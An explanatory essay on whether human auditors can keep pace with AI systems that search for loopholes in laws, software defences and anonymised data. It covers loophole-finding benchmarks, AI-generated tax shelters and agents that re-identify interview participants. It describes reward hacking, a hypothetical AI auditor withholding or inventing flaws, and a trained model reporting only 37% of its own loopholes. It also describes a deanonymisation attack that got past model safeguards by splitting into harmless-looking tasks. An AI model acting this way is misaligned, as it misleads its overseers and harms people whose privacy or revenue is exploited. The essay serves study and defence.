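# Can human auditors keep up with AI systems at finding flaws in rules, data protection and verification schemes?

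## What it means to keep up with an AI that searches for flaws

Tax law, data-protection rules, software defences and arms inspections are all safety regimes, meaning sets of rules, technical protections and checks that aim to keep some activity within limits. A regime has a flaw, or loophole, when someone can defeat its purpose while still passing its checks. For example, a company might route profits through foreign subsidiaries to escape a tax, or a hacker might send a program an input its programmers never considered. Auditors look for flaws on behalf of the people who rely on the regime. They may be tax officials, security researchers, journalists or, increasingly, AI systems. Until recently, auditors and attackers were both human and roughly equal at searching. AI systems that search well change this, and it is unclear whether people can still find the flaws in time, or what they can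 rely on if they cannot.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell stated an early, general version of this worry, which he calls the loophole principle. If a machine is intelligent enough and has an incentive to reach some outcome, people will generally fail to write prohibitions that stop it, because the incentive remains and the machine will find a permitted act with much the same effect. The principle is informal and does not specify how intelligent the machine must be. In a 2022 essay, Russell stressed how hard it is to specify objectives completely and correctly, and proposed making machines uncertain about their true objectives, which should make them more deferential and easier to control.

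Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, extended the worry to social institutions in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), a Belfer Center report. He defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. His main example is the US tax code, which runs to about 2,600 pages of statute, or some 70,000 pages with regulations and rulings. Tax lawyers already search it for loopholes, and some of the best lie between the laws of different countries, where no single legislature would notice them. Schneier suggested that an AI given the whole code and told to minimise tax might find dozens of new loopholes, or thousands. He knew of no system of government that could deal with even hundreds at once.

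He also expected ambiguity to protect most institutions for a while, because a computer needs formal rules and some feedback before it can optimise anything. That protection still partly held in early 2025. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that exposed a loophole in a worked example, but its developers found that even the larger language models were not good enough at turning legal text into formal rules. This was a limit on the models' ability, and such limits have not lasted long.

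### Four tasks, and three ways to fall behind

Auditing consists of four tasks, and AI need not speed them up equally:

- finding a flaw;
- confirming that a reported flaw is real, and judging how serious it is;
- showing that no flaw remains;
- repairing the rule or system so that the flaw no longer works, preferably without opening a new one.

When reports arrive in bulk, confirmation turns into triage, the sorting of real flaws from false ones and serious ones from minor ones.

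The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Schneier also discusses, shows how much the tasks can differ. Volkswagen engineers wrote engine software that detected an official test and turned on full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The cheating took years to find but was comparatively simple to confirm, because scientists at West Virginia University could test the cars in a way that the software did not detect. Their result could not rule out similar software in other cars, and it did not fix the cars that had it.

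Whether a flaw gets fixed depends on who has the power to change the rule and whether they want to. When a 2017 US law capped the deduction for property taxes, some taxpayers thought of paying the next year's tax early. The tax authority ruled within days that this mostly would not work. Other loopholes can only be closed by an act of Congress. Lobbyists put some of these there on purpose, so the people who benefit already know about them before a tool finds them. The developers of the 2025 prototype left changes to the law to human policy-makers.

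"Out-pacing" is ambiguous too. An AI may find the same flaws as people but *faster*, in which case the delay between discovery and repair matters most. It may find them *more cheaply*, so that a tax scheme that once paid only for a multinational with a large legal team becomes worthwhile for a small firm, and attackers can search obscure rules that nobody had thought worth the lawyers' fees. Or it may find flaws that *people cannot find*, whatever their budget. The Belfer Center report raises this last possibility for finance, where some hacks might be beyond human comprehension, so nobody would notice them.

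These senses are easily confused. A model that rediscovers a hundred known loopholes overnight is certainly fast and probably cheap, but because people found those loopholes first, the result is not evidence that it can find flaws people cannot. Auditors can respond to an attacker's speed and low cost by using the same tools. If people cannot find the flaws themselves, however, auditors depend on a machine to find them and can at most confirm its findings, provided they can follow what it shows them.

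### Why a flaw is easier to show than its absence

People can often check a flaw that they would have struggled to find. A searcher may try a million inputs before one crashes a program, but an auditor only has to run that one input to confirm the crash. A tax scheme that takes months to devise may take an afternoon to work through on paper. The crashing input and the worked-out tax return are certificates, short pieces of evidence that let a weak checker confirm a claim that was hard to establish. Such certificates are the main reason to hope that people can audit systems that search better than they do.

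In general, the claim that no flaw is left has no proof this short. Schneier suggests, by analogy with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that every system of rules will always have exploitable gaps, though Gödel's result concerns only what formal mathematical systems can prove. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a much more relevant theorem. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program that an AI assistant submits and must decide whether to let it run. One rule forbids a certain operation, which he calls opening the safe. If a program does open the safe, the number of steps it takes to do so is a simple certificate, because the gatekeeper can run the program for that many steps and see the violation. But a program that has run for a thousand steps without opening the safe may still open it on the next one.

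Reading the code does not always help either. Take a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds a solution. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that could certify every safe program, with evidence a machine can check in finite time, could therefore prove every unsolvable puzzle of this kind unsolvable. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules that out. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To certify this program as safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproven when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

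The theorem is about the worst case. Many programs can be proved safe, and a gatekeeper may refuse any program that arrives without a proof, though this turns away some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can do its job without a verdict on every program, so long as there is a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. A time limit also makes every question decidable, but in the worst case the gatekeeper must run the program for nearly the whole limit to get the answer. His simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone builds them on purpose, which an auditor's opponent may do.

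Some flaws are hard to confirm even after they have been found. Suppose a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and one of two runs with different secrets has published less than the other. The program may be leaking the secret, or the shorter run may just be slow, and an auditor can't tell which by watching for any finite time. In law, a court may have to decide whether a scheme is abusive or merely clever. Volume can also be a problem, since ten thousand certificates that each take an hour to check require ten thousand hours of work. In software, AI already finds flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them.

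### The arithmetic of search

Auditors who cannot prove that a regime has no flaws can still try to find the flaws before an attacker does. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson used a calculation to argue that defenders will usually fail at this. He supposed that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester takes a billion hours on average to find any particular one. The attacker has a day job and manages 1,000 hours of testing a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments. After a year the attacker has found one bug and the defender 100,000, but the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only 10%.

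Anderson gives the auditor ten million hours, but at his own rate of discovery that would yield only about 10,000 bugs, and the figure that fits his result is 100 million hours. A tester who spends *t* hours has found any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is a billion hours. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours has an almost exactly one-in-a-million chance of finding any given flaw, and so can expect to find one of the million flaws. The auditor's chance is about 9.5%, which means finding about 95,000 flaws. Despite putting in a hundred thousand times the attacker's effort, the auditor will probably miss the flaw the attacker found. Anderson concluded that a moderately resourced attacker can break anything large and complex.

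Now give both sides the same AI tool and let it multiply the value of every hour they spend.

| Speed-up for both sides | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of all flaws the auditor finds | Flaws the attacker has and the auditor lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.5% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 37 | 37 | 97.5% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The number of flaws the attacker finds grows in proportion to the speed-up, while the share that the auditor misses shrinks exponentially. The first effect is larger initially, so the auditor's position worsens until the speed-up reaches tenfold, and returns to its starting point only at about 37-fold. At a hundredfold, the attacker has only about a 1 in 220 chance of finding a flaw that the auditor has missed.

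Speed also makes a failed search stronger evidence that a flaw is absent. A search that takes 100 million hours misses any given flaw about nine times in ten, so failing to find the flaw is very weak evidence that it isn't there. Over the same number of hours, a search a hundred times as fast misses it about once in 22,000 times. Failing to find it then is real statistical evidence of its absence, though not proof, at least for flaws of the kind the tool can find.

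Working from a somewhat different model, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found the same rise and fall. They count "zero days", software vulnerabilities that the attacker knows and the defender does not. With *N* vulnerabilities in all, attacker's effort *A* and defender's effort *D*, and one unit of effort for each expected discovery, the attacker can expect

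min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

zero days. Take ten vulnerabilities and equal effort. The attacker does best when each side finds five, with an expected 2.5 zero days, and has none once each side finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the defender to a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless, because the attacker walks round it, so the second half adds far more than the first.

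In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a tester never spends time finding the same flaw twice, whereas in Anderson's, repeat finds become more and more common. This difference moves the peak of the curve. With Anderson's numbers in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the auditor is worst off at a fivefold speed-up, and the danger is gone at tenfold. The shape of the curve therefore looks fairly robust, but the location of the peak does not. That is a problem because an auditor would most like to know which side of the peak a given regime is on.

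Both versions also assume that the flaws are finite in number and that nobody adds new ones during the search. This is reasonable for a fixed version of a program but doubtful for a tax code, which legislators keep amending and which applies to whatever arrangements people can invent. The turn may also never come if the defender cannot cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is probably like this, with more missiles getting through as both sides fire more.

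The argument also assumes that both sides have equally capable tools, and a small advantage for the attacker weakens it greatly. Suppose that one flaw in a hundred can be found by the attacker's system but not the auditor's. With a hundredfold speed-up, the attacker then expects to find one such flaw, and so has one usable flaw, as it did before either side had AI. Being able to find flaws that the other side cannot is worth more here than any advantage in speed. If both sides instead use similar systems, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this correlation favours the defender.

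The sum also counts a flaw as harmless once the auditor has found it, which is true only if repair follows promptly. If both sides search a hundred times faster but repair stays at 95,000 randomly chosen flaws a year, the auditor knows of nearly every flaw, yet the attacker still has about 90 that work. This is probably the most realistic of the three departures for any regime that is slow to change its rules.

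Anderson saw a few solutions that do not depend on defenders finding bugs before attackers do. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Or designers could make the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find all of its bugs. He doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make life harder for the developers whose applications they wanted to attract.

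Russell and Schneier can both be right, because the arithmetic differs between the cases they describe. Schneier thinks defence wins in the end, after a dangerous transition in which attackers use the new tools on old laws and old code. Legislators could run a bill through an AI before they vote on it and close the loopholes it finds. This case falls on the right-hand side of the curve, and it requires a list of flaws that an auditor can come close to exhausting. Russell's principle is about people who write prohibitions against a machine cleverer than they are. The tools are unequal from the start, and if the machine can always find another route, the list of flaws has no end.

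### Relying on a stronger searcher

To get a hundredfold speed-up, auditors have to hand the search to an AI system that may be more capable than they are. They then have to check that system as well as whatever they are auditing. Research on scalable oversight studies how a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a stronger system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, but the eventual aim is for people to oversee systems that surpass them. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. The paper covers several methods of scalable oversight, including recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and weak-to-strong generalisation. In many of these methods, a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which, once it has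 passed, checks the next.

Keeping up is difficult because AI systems also find loopholes in the instructions people give them. Developers train many systems by scoring their behaviour, and a system can often earn a high score in a way the score's designer did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. Schneier's essay *When AIs Start Hacking* describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wanted it to stop bumping into furniture. The training rewarded it for not setting off its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors on the back. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking to a corporation that is supposed to make profits within the law and hires a large team of lawyers to avoid tax legally. Like a tax statute, a score has gaps because nobody can write down everything they mean.

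An AI auditor may also learn to exploit the way it is scored. If its developers reward it for the number of flaws it reports, it may learn to produce plausible false ones, which the people doing triage will spend time checking. If they reward it for systems that pass inspection, it may learn to search less thoroughly. Neither failure is inevitable, but the calculations above leave out both because they assume that the human auditor learns of every flaw the tool finds. A tool that finds every flaw but withholds one in a hundred leaves an attacker as well off as a tool that can't detect those flaws.

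## Laws and regulations: AI models that rediscover known loopholes

Laws, like the scores used to train AI, leave much of their purpose unwritten, so a model that has learned reward hacking might also exploit gaps in laws unprompted. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* using SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems.

### How SocioHack works

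Thirty-two of the rule systems are historical. Liu and colleagues took real regulations in which people had found loopholes, such as US rules on share sales by company insiders, airlines' ticket conditions and the salary cap in American basketball. They removed the amendments that later closed the loopholes and used them as an answer key. Another 20 are synthetic. A language model wrote each around a chosen type of loophole, and human annotators revised it until the loophole was discoverable but not obvious. The remaining 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, moved to settings such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance so that knowledge of real institutions would not help.

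The model being trained is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights. Its prompt contains a regulation, a role, a task and a list of what earns and loses points, but no instruction to look for loopholes. In each round it writes six plans in plain language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It identifies which actions from a fixed list each plan contains, applies rules about their effects, and adds up the points. Qwen has no access to the list of actions or the rules, so it cannot simply try combinations of actions.

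A plan that breaks the regulation earns no reward. Other plans earn a reward that rises with their score relative to the rest of their round, plus a bonus for beating the previous best. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce the better plans. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a patch forbidding it and adds the patch to the regulation for the next round. After ten rounds and 60 plans, Liu and colleagues compared the loopholes the model had used with the amendments they had removed.

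They also gave the same budget of 60 plans to three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Plain sampling generates all the plans at once, without patches. Iterative prompting shows the model each new patch, and evolutionary search combines and mutates the best plans so far. In the table, recall is the share of amendments whose loophole at least one plan exploited, and precision is the share of the collected strategies that match an amendment.

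| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Plain sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Four other models trained the same way found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes, so the behaviour is not unique to Qwen.

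In the precision figure, a strategy counts as correct if it matches an amendment, even if it would not work in practice. A real loophole that regulators never noticed would count as an error. About 13% of the trained model's distinct strategies on historical rules matched no amendment. Liu and colleagues call these novel true positives but warn that such strategies need a feasibility check, and no lawyer confirmed that they would work.

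### From airline tickets to drug patents

The airline environment illustrates the model's strategies. A flight from A to C with a change at B sometimes costs less than a flight from A to B, so a traveller bound for B can buy the longer ticket and leave the airport at B. This is called hidden-city ticketing. The traveller can take only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to C, and an airline that notices may confiscate the traveller's frequent-flyer miles. In the simulation, the traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and fifty points for arriving. The trained model's plan was to look for hidden-city tickets, take only hand luggage, keep frequent-flyer accounts away from unusual bookings and compare fuel surcharges between airlines. The AI judge matched this single plan to nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

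That seems generous, because much of the plan is ordinary travel advice, such as booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead in the browser's incognito mode. The judge counted its suggestion to compare fuel surcharges as an attack on a gap that airlines later closed by auditing those surcharges. A plan that lists enough tricks can match many amendments without working out any of the tricks, and Liu and colleagues accept that the judge may give broad strategies too much credit. When they tested the judge on 100 pairs of strategy and amendment, it agreed with the final human verdict on 93. The two human annotators initially agreed on only 83, so whether a plan exploits a given loophole is partly a matter of opinion.

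In the drug-patent environment, the model's discoveries followed the history of US law. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, a brand-name company that sues a generic competitor can hold up approval of the generic for 30 months, and companies once used several such delays on the same drug. The first patch in the run closed this loophole, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited payments to generic makers to stay off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches restricted product hopping, in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug before the generic arrives. Congress had not banned product hopping by 2026, but the practice was already publicly debated and bills to ban it were pending.

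Liu and colleagues then extended training to 100 rounds in five environments. The drug-patent run produced 64 distinct loopholes and 58 patches, while the basketball run produced only 12 of each. Loopholes kept accumulating to the end, but many were old ones reworded to satisfy the latest patch, because the patches often banned the visible trick and not the mechanism behind it. This seems to fit Russell's loophole principle, with two qualifications. Scores peaked by the halfway point in every run, so the later loopholes were worth less. The patches were written by a language model, and a good legislative drafter might have targeted the mechanism.

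Safeguards inside the model did little to stop models from searching for loopholes. Models often refused prompts that directly instructed them to hack the system, but almost never refused prompts that gave them the same rules and a score to maximise. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first success but barely changed recall. When Liu and colleagues had the trained model review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. Auditors who rely on such a model to report its own loopholes would miss most of them.

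### How much of this is discovery?

SocioHack cannot show that the model searches better than people, because Liu and colleagues did not ask lawyers to attempt the same task, and people had already found every loophole in the historical answer key. Human foresight may be easy to beat, though. Construction Physics' *How Predictable Are Laws?* gives examples of US laws whose authors missed their main effects. Congress added the requirement for environmental impact statements to the National Environmental Policy Act at the last minute, and environmental groups took several months to realise how powerful a weapon it was. A 28-year-old junior lawyer wrote the provision behind the 401(k) retirement account, and officials estimated that its effect on revenue would be negligible. By 2014, retirement plans of this type were costing the government an estimated $61.4 billion a year. These lawmakers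 were not searching for surprises, however, so the examples are weak evidence of what a team of experts would find in 60 attempts.

The model may also have remembered the historical loopholes, since Liu and colleagues took them from news reports, forums and policy documents, the kind of text that language models train on. The model's results on fictional rules, such as those of an interstellar alliance, are better evidence of discovery because nobody has written about their loopholes. The trained model still found 52% of these, so memory can't be the whole explanation. But a language model inserted them using a list of ten standard types, so they may be easier to spot than the accidental gaps in a real statute.

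Reinforcement learning contributed less than the headline figure suggests. The published percentages are consistent with ten amendments for each historical rule system, or 320 in all. If that is the count, the trained model found 196, and the untrained model found 172 through plain sampling. On the synthetic rules, evolutionary search was very slightly ahead of reinforcement learning, and on the fictional rules, plain sampling beat reinforcement learning by more than eight points. Training on historical rules carried over to the other two sets. The best version of that model beat direct training by more than 15 points on both, but it was chosen after the results were known, which inflates its lead. The model evidently had most of the ability before training, so anyone who can download it, including the regulator, can ask it for 60 plans.

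### Legal Zero-Days

A harder test produced much lower scores. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, look for the legal equivalent of a software vulnerability that the defender does not know about. Their definition has five parts:

- the flaw is a new discovery about how a law works, or how several laws interact;
- it takes effect at once, without a court case or an official's decision;
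- it emerges from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute does not count;
- it seriously impairs government or some other function of society;
- it takes weeks or months to put right.

Sadler and Sherburn's main example is the Australian dual-citizenship crisis of 2017. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but some members were dual citizens under other countries' laws. Nobody had changed the law, but the discovery forced out the deputy prime minister, threatened the government's majority and cast doubt on many official decisions. Australia needed about 18 months and a series of by-elections to recover. Human experts found this flaw and similar ones. In New Zealand, for example, they discovered in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly. Sadler and Sherburn infer that many more flaws of this kind remain.

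Researchers asked lawyers to add flaws to existing statutes so that AI models could be tested without publicising real flaws. For each puzzle, a lawyer chose a clause on which much of the law depended and altered it in a way that looked harmless. In one puzzle, small changes to some definitions meant that the law no longer covered conduct that people would expect to be illegal. Each puzzle took between three and ten hours to make. The models received the original law and the altered one, and had to identify the serious defect and explain its consequences. OpenAI's o3 graded the answers, and its grades matched the lawyers' on all 25 answers used to check it.

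The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 10% of attempts, with a margin of error of 13.5 points. OpenAI's o3 managed 6.7%, and the others scored between 1.9% and 5.2%. Sadler and Sherburn expected legal experts to do much better but report no human scores. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes the later journal version, in which no model scored above 10% either. That version used nine puzzles from Australia, the UK, India and Brazil. Every model failed on four of them, and success rates on the other five ranged from 3% to 30%.

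These results and SocioHack's 61% are closer than they appear. Sadler and Sherburn measure how often a single attempt succeeds, whereas Liu and colleagues count a loophole as found if any of 60 attempts exploits it. If attempts were independent, 60 tries at a puzzle with a 3% success rate would have an 84% chance of solving it at least once. The chance would be higher for the other solvable puzzles, so a searcher with 60 tries at each would solve nearly five of the nine. But for the hardest of those five, only about two of the 60 answers would be right, and someone would have to pick them out.

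The puzzles were easier than real law because the lawyers had cut the texts down to the relevant sections, but harder because only one answer counted as correct and the models had no search tools. All six models date from the first half of 2025, so the 10% figure is probably a poor guide to what current ones can do. Legal tests become outdated quickly; Vals AI no longer runs *CaseLaw* (2026), its set of questions about Canadian court cases, on new models because performance has saturated.

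In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law. As far as they know, none had been recorded before. They published only those they thought would do no serious harm if exploited. They also point out that courts block most exploits through interpretation, so a gap in the text may not be exploitable in practice.

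### A new tax shelter, and the cost of checking it

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models from 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 36 known US tax-avoidance strategies, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive and suspect transactions. For each strategy, the models were given the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete plan. A tax expert judged 18 of the 72 plans fully workable. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think the models had memorised little, because a model that knew the published strategies could have recited them for full marks. The official descriptions are deliberately vague, to avoid helping other taxpayers copy the strategies.

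One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. A taxpayer becomes the largest participant in a common trust fund, a type of pooled investment. The fund buys a straddle, a pair of bets in which one loses as much as the other gains. It closes the losing bet first and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. The other participants then put in more money, which increases their share. When the fund closes the winning bet, most of the taxable gain goes to them. Because both bets close in the same tax year, the plan avoids a restriction that Congress placed on straddles. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and tax documents and found no sign of the idea, though a tax adviser may have already thought of it and kept it secret. Even so, the plan is better evidence than anything in SocioHack's historical set that a model can find a loophole before the authorities do.

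Newer models were poor at recognising a bad plan. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered a step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy was certain to fail. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still rated between 12 and 20 of the 36 as viable. When these models graded the free-form plans, their grades correlated only weakly to moderately with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Human checking is expensive, because each strategy in the collection took at least nine hours of expert work to construct and verify, and many tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour.

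A tax scheme can also succeed without being lawful. US practice distinguishes a viable scheme, which has enough legal basis that the taxpayer may avoid penalties, from a correct one, which would win in court. Many schemes are only viable, and their users hope that nobody audits them. If AI makes viable schemes easy to produce, the tax authority loses revenue on every scheme it has no time to challenge, including those it would defeat in court.

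### Standards in place of exact rules

Lawmakers can respond to loophole-hunting by writing fewer exact rules and relying more on standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, states an aim and leaves a court to decide afterwards whether someone met it. Tax courts apply a standard called substance over form when they tax a transaction according to its economic effect, whatever its documents call it. A judge could use it to disallow the loss from the trust fund's straddle if the straddle served no purpose apart from creating that loss. Unlike a list of patches, a standard can defeat a loophole that no drafter foresaw.

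Standards make the law less predictable. An honest business can't always tell from a standard whether its plans are lawful, and may have to pay for advice or abandon something harmless. Courts also apply standards one case at a time. That works while unusual schemes are rare, but if AI produces thousands of plausible ones, most will run for years before a court rules on them. AI might help by predicting how a court would rule, so that honest people could get an answer in advance. But a schemer could use the same predictor to optimise against the standard, by testing thousands of plans and keeping those predicted to be lawful.

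A standard also would not have helped in some of the cases described above. The Australian ban on dual citizens was an exact rule, and a court could hardly have waived it because the result was inconvenient. In the puzzle with the altered definitions, judges would have had to penalise conduct that the text no longer prohibited, which courts are rightly reluctant to do.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) sets out a research programme that would change the AI systems that search for loopholes instead of the law. Its proposals include designing AI systems to comply with legal rules and adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide their reasoning. A system that interpreted a rule according to its purpose should avoid many of the plans that SocioHack rewards. This protects a legal system only from AI whose developers adopt the approach, and people who want to avoid tax have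 good reason to choose a different model.

### Searching a draft before it takes effect

Legislators can also search for loopholes themselves before a law takes effect. Liu and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to stress-test proposed legislation, and Diakopoulos urges governments to scan existing law as well as new bills. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, compares this approach to Microsoft's use of a model checker (a tool that applies mathematical logic to software) to catch faults in device drivers before they shipped.

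The comparison is encouraging, but a model checker works on code with an exact meaning, so somebody has to translate the statute into that form first. The prototype in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* depends on such a translation. As Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe it, software agents explore the moves that a formal model of the law permits, and unusually profitable sequences point to possible abuse. Translating even a few sections takes a lot of work. Language models can read the statute directly, but if they find no loophole, that is only statistical evidence that the draft is sound.

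Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that a member of the public in Estonia used AI to build an error checker for legislation. It flagged a mistake that let online casinos escape tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Virginia's governor ordered state agencies to use an AI platform to help cut regulation by a third. A tool that looks for rules to remove might delete a safeguard whose purpose is not obvious, so its output also needs to be checked for loopholes.

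Testing a draft rule takes a lot of expert time. Liu and colleagues treat their model's loopholes as hypotheses that a specialist must verify before anyone acts on them. If each of the 64 from the long drug-patent run took the nine hours that Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed for a tax strategy, checking them would take 576 hours for one set of rules. Even simple tasks can need more human time than machine time. Stokel-Walker describes a British government tool that sorted over 50,000 consultation responses in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the result. Astera's *Politico сообщило об ошибках в подготовленных с помощью ИИ законопроектах в США*, a Russian summary of a Politico story, reports that lawyers in the US House of Representatives sometimes spend longer correcting an AI-drafted bill than they would have spent writing it from scratch.

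Closing the loopholes also makes the rules less predictable. Each of the 58 patches to the drug-patent rules would add a condition for honest companies to read and obey, and could create new gaps. Drafters can limit this by finding and changing the mechanism that several loopholes share, though this takes more skill than banning each trick separately.

A single search before enactment is also not enough. A statute may stay the same for decades, and the clause behind the Australian crisis had been in force for 116 years. Meanwhile, the models people use to search statutes improve every few months. Other laws change too, and their interaction with the statute is often what matters.

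## Anonymised data: AI agents that identify people in redacted records

An organisation that publishes personal data has to find flaws in its anonymisation before release, because it can do little once other people have downloaded copies. A legislature, by contrast, can amend a statute after learning of a loophole. Hospitals, companies and researchers usually anonymise records by removing names, addresses and other direct identifiers. The anonymisation fails if someone can use the remaining details to work out whose record it is, which is called re-identification.

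### The Anthropic Interviewer case

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. Its model Claude had conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each. According to Anthropic (2025), 125 of the participants were scientists, and all participants had agreed to the public release. The company redacted details such as names and publication titles.

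Claude began each scientist's interview by asking about a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. A detailed account of a project can identify the published paper almost as clearly as the paper's title does. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, describes an attack that exploits such accounts. A language model first picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An AI agent with web search then looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. The agent gave seven matches its highest rating, and Li accepted six of them after checking the papers. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. A match doesn't always identify one person, because a paper can have several authors, but some of the matches were theses, which have only one. Li got around the models' safeguards by dividing the attack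 into tasks that looked harmless.

Some participants had criticised their colleagues or doubted their own technical skills. Others described uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid. Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release, and suggested taking the data down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says that it may publish de-identified responses, depending on what participants choose during the session.

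Consent is a weak defence here because participants could not easily tell which details to leave out. In several of Li's matches, no single answer revealed the project, but Claude's follow-up questions drew out enough details to identify it. The script for the general workforce also assured people that nobody would attribute their answers to them personally.

In February 2026, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues reported a more direct attack on the same scientists' interviews in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They gave an agent a profile drawn from each transcript and openly asked it to identify the person. The agent named someone for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and the researchers judged nine of these identifications correct, a precision of 82%. It refused or gave up on the other 22.

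These counts depend on the researchers' judgement, since only the participants could confirm a match. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also matched six of the scientists but could not tell whether they were the same six Li had matched. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (October 2026) ran agents on all 1,250 interviews and accepted 43 matches, or 3.4%. They required the same name in at least three of four runs, which filters out lucky guesses but not a mistake the agent makes every time. Confirming a match is therefore much harder than confirming a software crash, and a wrong match can harm someone who never took part.

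### Tests with known answers

Lermen and colleagues also built tests with known answers. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and an agent with web search then tried to work out who each user was. It identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct.

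In a second test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model summarised the profiles, a similarity search produced a shortlist of 100 accounts, and other models picked the best match and rated their confidence in it. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of matches were correct, this method found 45.1% of the people. An older statistical method found 0.1% and the similarity search alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the models' reasoning about the shortlist.

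People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that the profiles they tested are easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real targets, but not necessarily the share of people identified. The comparison with the older method's 0.1% also overstates the models' advantage, because that method was adapted from one designed for tables of film ratings, not career histories.

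Ko and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the film ratings themselves. Netflix had released anonymised ratings for a contest, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knows a few of a subscriber's ratings can often find the whole record. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents a few of one subscriber's ratings, with some stars and dates altered, and asked them to find the matching record among 1,000. Given eight ratings, Narayanan and Shmatikov's method and both AI models succeeded at least 97% of the time. Given only two, GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases, the older method in 56.0% to 60.2%, depending on its settings, and Claude 4.5 in 53.3%. The agents' main advantage was that they needed only plain-English instructions, whereas experts had to design the older method.

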